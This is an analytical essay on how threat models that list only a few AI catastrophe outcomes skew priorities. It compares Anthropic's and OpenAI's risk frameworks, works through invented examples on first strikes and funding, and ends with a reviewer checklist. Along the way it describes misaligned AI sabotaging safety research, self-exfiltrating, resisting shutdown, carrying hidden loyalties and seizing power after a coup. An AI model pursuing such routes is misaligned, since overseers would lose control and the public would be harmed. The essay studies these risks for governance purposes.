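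Some critics reject assigning these probabilities at all. The essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* points out that governments have to set priorities, and that they don't worry much about an alien invasion even though one is possible. The residual is most exposed to this criticism because it has the least evidence behind it. But a forecaster who reports a range of 12% to 24%, and explains that the gap covers futures nobody has described, has at least shown which part of the estimate is a guess. If a government would do the same thing at 12% as at 24%, it can act without narrowing the range.

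## How an incomplete list distorts threat models and priorities

A threat model describes who or what could cause harm, and by which route. Companies and governments use threat models to decide what to measure, which defences to build and when to stop. Omitting an outcome can distort those decisions in four ways. Nobody watches for the missing outcome, and effort concentrates on the listed ones. If the list has only two outcomes, striking first can look rational. Critics who refute the argument for the listed disaster may conclude that there is no danger.

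### Outcomes nobody watches for

METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that the argument in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report left out the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research before it could do all of that research. Someone who watches only for full automation would see no reason to act until the speed-up was well under way.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risk, covers part of this middle case. Under version 3.4, in effect since July, AI research counts as automated if models could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if progress has doubled in speed and automation is a plausible cause. A 50% speed-up would not be enough, though the policy says that earlier thresholds with milder safeguards may be sensible.

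Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) bases its case that misalignment poses little risk on eight claims. The seventh, "Threat modeling is sufficient", explicitly claims that its list of threats is complete. The report examines eight pathways to catastrophe, such as a model sabotaging safety research or copying itself to outside computers, and treats harm by any other pathway as a separate residual, which is good practice. But the main evidence that this residual is small is that the company's staff looked for other pathways and found none that worried them. The experiments with shortened fault trees suggest that people are poor judges of what such a search has missed.

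### Which losses of control the frameworks name

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out the company's own approach to severe risks. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company meets legal requirements and serves as its public summary under the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. The table compares the risks listed in these two documents and in Anthropic's policy.

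| Outcome | Anthropic's scaling policy | OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | OpenAI's governance framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| A misaligned AI escapes or resists control | Listed, as sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely | Listed for further research, including resisting shutdown and undermining safeguards | Listed, as people's inability to direct, modify or shut down a model |
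| A few people use AI to seize power | Partly covered, through limits on insiders and "disruptions to the global balance of power" | Covered only by particular routes, such as hacking military systems | Partly covered, through manipulation that undermines democracy |
| People gradually lose influence without a seizure of power | Not a listed threshold | Not a listed category | Not a listed category |

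Anthropic's wording on sabotage is better than "kill or enslave" because it applies to any global catastrophe that the sabotage makes more likely, so nobody has to decide in advance what a victorious AI would do with people.

The definition of loss of control in OpenAI's governance framework concerns control over a single model, so it works well for an AI that escapes but poorly for gradual disempowerment. Suppose every bank, ministry and newspaper could switch off its own AI within an hour, but none could operate for a week without it. Each organisation could still direct, modify and shut down its models, but people as a whole might have lost the ability to change course.

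An AI company could reasonably reply that testing its own models can't prevent gradual disempowerment, which depends on what thousands of other organisations do. Anthropic says its policy isn't meant to cover every risk it considers important, and that its research on AI's effects on society addresses others. Omitting gradual disempowerment is harmful if governments and researchers assume that the companies are watching for it while the companies leave that to them.

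Listing an outcome doesn't ensure that anyone can detect it either. OpenAI describes its approach to harmful manipulation as exploratory and thinks monitoring after release may address it better than testing beforehand. Most of its risk tiers for loss of control are also exploratory, except those for AI self-improvement.

### Effort follows the list

The Preparedness Framework shows how listing a risk brings it resources. OpenAI measures its three "tracked" categories (biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement) at every covered release and prepares safeguards for each. If a model reaches the highest threshold in one of them, OpenAI is supposed to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. It plans no such halt for the categories still under research.

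To be tracked, a risk must be plausible, measurable, severe and new, and its harm must be either immediate or impossible to remedy. Each criterion is sensible for deciding what to test, but together they favour sudden disasters caused by one model's abilities. "Measurable" means that a test of the model closely tracks the potential for harm, and no test can show how many courts and companies will come to depend on the model. "Severe" means that thousands of people die or suffer grave injuries, or that the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars, so a bloodless coup that left the economy intact would not qualify.

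Permanent disempowerment could meet the last criterion, since by definition nobody could remedy it. But a forecaster would have to show in advance that it would be permanent, while people still seemed able to change their minds. In *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, Constantin (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was revising the framework after its Astra model came close to the critical threshold for cybersecurity. A danger already on the list had prompted the revision.

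The contents page of Anthropic's August report roughly shows how attention is distributed. The first six claims about misalignment, which mostly concern the named pathways, take up about 36 pages. The claim that the threat modelling is sufficient takes up about two, and the claim that deliberately engineered misalignment poses little risk takes up less than one. Page counts are a crude measure, and nobody can write 36 useful pages about pathways they haven't thought of. But deliberate engineering can be described in detail, so that difficulty doesn't explain why it gets less than a page.

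### Control by a few people

If a list contains only "humans in control" and "AI in control", a coup by a company's executives would count as the safe outcome. AI could make such a coup easier by doing the work of soldiers and officials who might otherwise refuse to take part.

An AI-enabled coup could happen in several ways. A head of state could openly equip the army with AI that obeys nobody else. Insiders at an AI company could train a hidden loyalty into a model that government agencies would then adopt. Or a small group could keep for itself a system far better at planning, hacking or designing weapons than anything its opponents had.

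Solving the alignment problem wouldn't prevent people from using AI to stage a coup. An AI that reliably did what its controllers wanted would help them if they attempted one. The defences against coups are different: audits that look for hidden loyalties, models that refuse to help with a coup no matter who asks, and rules that give courts, legislatures and rival agencies access to AI as capable as the executive's. Some measures against AI takeover could even make a coup more likely. If a government moved all advanced AI research into one secure project, inspectors would have fewer systems to check, but whoever ran the project would have no rivals.

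Anthropic addresses part of this problem by recommending that, once AI can automate research, developers ensure that even malicious insiders with the highest level of access gain little ability to cause a catastrophe. The controls would have to bind everyone "up to and including the company's CEO". But this recommendation is for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it cannot commit to following such recommendations unilaterally. Its own plan includes logging all critical AI development work and using AI to search the logs for suspicious behaviour by people as well as models.

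Putting coups on the list also weakens one argument that the risk of deliberately engineered misalignment is low. The argument is that few people would want to cause a catastrophe that would hurt them too, but someone who expected to rule afterwards would have a great deal to gain from a secretly loyal model.

The probabilities of a coup and an AI takeover can't be estimated entirely separately. Plotters who had replaced soldiers with AI would have to trust it, because they would have few people left to restrain it. A misaligned AI could help them win and then keep the power for itself. A forecaster should count that future only once, as either a coup or an AI takeover.

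### When striking first looks rational

In Salib and Goldstein's game, people and an AI can only attack or ignore each other, and attacking is the better move whatever the other side does. Governments can reason the same way about each other. The mathematician John von Neumann reportedly favoured a preventive nuclear attack on the Soviet Union early in the Cold War because he thought war was inevitable. If war is certain, it makes sense for a country to fight while it is ahead. The two countries instead spent four decades as hostile rivals without fighting each other directly, an outcome missing from the argument. That doesn't prove the risk of war was small.

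An invented example shows how much one missing outcome can matter. Suppose a government believes that either it or a rival will become dominant through AI. It values its own dominance at 100 and the rival's at 0, and thinks it has a 30% chance of winning the race, so waiting is worth 30. Destroying the rival's data centres now is worth 40, after allowing for the war that might follow, so if those are the only two ways the race can end, the government should attack.

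The example changes if we add a third outcome, coexistence, in which neither side dominates. The government values this outcome at 80. If coexistence has a 40% chance, and the chances of the other two outcomes shrink in proportion, the government has an 18% chance of winning the race. Waiting is then worth 18 + 32 = 50, so attacking is a mistake. Waiting is the better choice whenever coexistence has more than a 20% chance.

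*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) contains a sentence that could start such an argument. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, rejects a pause in AI development partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". Taken alone, this suggests a race that either democracies or authoritarian states must win. But the essay proposes speed limits on self-improving AI, and supports coordination with China on safety alongside export controls. It doesn't argue for attacking anyone. Its proposals make sense only if the race could end in some way other than one side's victory.

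### Refuting extinction is not enough

The belief that AI will either kill everyone or turn out fine can mislead people who doubt that AI will kill everyone as much as people who expect it to. Brennan-Marquez, for example, expects a misaligned AI to spare us and suggests that even domestication needn't be bad. But even if a misaligned AI did spare us, people could still lose all say over their future.

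A milder case appears in *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026), which used language models to extract the arguments from interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast. In one interview, the computer scientist Yann LeCun concluded that catastrophic risks such as rogue superintelligence, bioweapons and AI-driven persuasion were overstated and manageable. He argued, among other things, that everyone would have a personal AI assistant, which would block manipulative AI much as a spam filter blocks junk mail, and that breakthroughs spread too quickly for anyone to keep a decisive lead.

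These replies are relevant to a sudden takeover, but they don't address gradual disempowerment. The assistants could even contribute to it, since people would be relying on AI to decide what they read. A listener who concluded that AI poses no problems at all would be mistaken, but LeCun didn't draw that conclusion himself.

Listeners often have to guess what a speaker has ruled out. Across all the interviews, Koçak and colleagues found that speakers left about 40% of their premises about definitions unstated. An optimist who says AI won't be catastrophic may mean that it won't kill everyone, or that people will stay in charge.

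### Two projects and three lists

As an example with invented figures, suppose a funder can afford one of two projects that cost the same. The funder puts the chance of AI takeover at 20%, gradual disempowerment at 15% and a human power grab at 8%, treating the three as mutually exclusive. Project A would cut the risk of takeover by a quarter, or 5 percentage points. Project B would strengthen courts and elections against the other two outcomes, cutting their combined 23% risk by a third, or about 7.7 points.

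| List the funder uses | Value of A | Value of B | Better project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover or safe human control | 5 | 0 | A |
| All three bad outcomes, equally bad | 5 | 7.7 | B |
| All three, with B's outcomes half as bad as takeover | 5 | 3.8 | A |

With the short list, project B looks worthless however well it works, because the funder has counted the outcomes it protects against as safe. Adding an unexplained "anything else" entry of 23% wouldn't help much, since nobody can design a project against an outcome they haven't described.

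Even with the longer list, the choice depends on how bad and how likely B's outcomes are. B is better only if its outcomes are more than about 65% as bad as takeover. If they are equally bad, B is better only if their combined probability is above 15%. A funder who chose A using the first row would spend the money the same way as one who chose it using the third, but only the funder using the third row could explain what evidence would change the decision.

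Suppose project A also makes AI more obedient, which raises the chance of a human power grab from 8% to 10%. If a power grab is as bad as an AI takeover, A's net benefit falls from 5 percentage points to 3. The two-outcome list would hide that loss, because it counts a world ruled by a few people as human control.

### When a finer list changes little

A more detailed list of outcomes isn't always worth making. In notes for Redwood Research on deaths from a takeover, Greenblatt writes that "on typical worldviews", whether you think a takeover has a 10% or a 90% chance of causing extinction probably shouldn't change your actions much. Greenblatt says the same about expecting a takeover to kill 25% of people or 90%. People lose their power in every case, which is a strong reason to prevent a takeover whatever the death toll.

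How far this holds depends on how bad a takeover with survivors would be. In the table, project A still reduces the probability of takeover by 5 percentage points, and each percentage point of extinction risk counts as 1. The severity figures are invented.

| Main concern | A takeover with survivors, compared with extinction | Value of A if extinction has a 10% chance | Value of A if extinction has a 90% chance |
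|---|---|---|---|
| The long-run future | 90% as bad | 4.55 | 4.95 |
| The survival of people alive today | 20% as bad | 1.40 | 4.60 |

Someone who cares mainly about the long-run future would value project A almost equally in both cases. For someone who mainly wants people alive today to survive, its value more than triples. If the alternative were a project against natural pandemics worth 3 on the same scale, the first person would always choose A, but the second would choose A only if they thought extinction was likely.

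Some decisions also depend directly on how many people a takeover would kill. Suppose a war would kill 30% of humanity but prevent an otherwise certain takeover. Someone who counted only deaths would favour the war if the takeover would kill 90% of people and oppose it if the takeover would kill 25%. Both figures are within the range that Greenblatt says should rarely matter. Someone who thought permanent disempowerment was almost as bad as death might favour the war in either case.

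A government choosing how to prepare for AI takeover attempts needs to know why people would die as well as how many. Greenblatt points out that measures which fail to stop a takeover in the long run could still reduce deaths from failed attempts along the way. For example, protective equipment would help if a rogue AI released a virus in a bid for power, but it wouldn't save anyone if industrial activity boiled the oceans.

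Greenblatt's point is about dividing takeover into more and less deadly versions, which mostly have the same remedy. It isn't a reason to leave out coups or gradual disempowerment, because preventing an AI from seizing power doesn't prevent either of them. A finer list is most useful when it separates outcomes that need different defences because they have different causes.

### A ban or many smaller measures

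Yudkowsky and Soares believe that if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like current methods, everyone will die. They therefore prioritize an international ban, which they think no other measure can replace. If every listed path without a ban leads to extinction, it matters little who controls AI companies or how governments tax them.

A critic who agrees that the danger is serious can reach very different priorities by listing more ways to avoid it. One reviewer of Yudkowsky and Soares's book estimates a 10% chance that nobody builds superintelligent agents. If somebody does, the reviewer sees a 70% chance that ordinary training aligns them well enough and, if it doesn't, a 70% chance that better methods will. If those fail too, the reviewer gives a 60% chance that a frightening near-miss leads people to shut the systems down and, if that doesn't happen, a 20% chance that the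 AI can't defeat humanity. The chance that none of the five happens is 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8, or about 2.6%. The reviewer concludes that alignment research is hugely important and that many other measures are worth taking.

The same reviewer puts the chance that AI leads to extinction or permanent disempowerment in other ways at about 8%. If the two figures don't overlap, these other routes account for about three quarters of the total risk. Even someone who thinks misaligned AI will probably not be a disaster therefore has a reason to spend a good deal on preventing dangers such as coups.

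A high probability of doom doesn't by itself make a ban the only worthwhile measure. Suppose a pessimist gives each of the five ways out a 1% chance, which makes doom about 95% likely. If research could raise the chance of one of them by 20 percentage points, the probability of doom would fall by about 19 points. The same increase in the chance that better alignment methods succeed would lower the reviewer's 2.6% by less than 2 points. To conclude that only a ban is worth pursuing, the pessimist also has to believe that no amount of work could make the other ways out viable in time. Yudkowsky and Soares do expect alignment research to come too late, and that belief explains why their priorities differ from their critics' more than their estimate of the risk does.

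A ban on superintelligence would also help with some outcomes missing from a two-outcome list, since nobody could use superintelligence for a coup if it didn't exist. But weaker AI could still help a small group take power, or lead institutions to stop depending on people, so supporters of a ban still need to plan for both.

### A checklist for reviewers

Someone reviewing a threat model can look for these distortions with seven checks:

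1. **Find the end states.** Write down every bad outcome the model covers, the period it considers and what it means by "loss of control".
2. **Ask who is watching.** For each outcome, name a measurement that would reveal it and someone with the authority to respond. If another organisation is supposed to be responsible, check that it agrees.
3. **Read the entry criteria.** See which outcomes they exclude, such as harm that builds up slowly or kills nobody.
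4. **Replace "humans" with names.** Wherever the model says that humans stay in control, ask which humans, and who could remove them.
5. **Test any advice to act first.** Add an outcome in which neither side wins, and calculate how likely it would have to be for waiting to be the better choice.
6. **Check what a rebuttal covers.** If the model dismisses extinction, see whether its reasons also apply to coups and gradual disempowerment.
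7. **Rank the priorities again.** Give each missing outcome a plausible range of probabilities and severities. If the ranking stays the same throughout, the shorter list is good enough for that decision.
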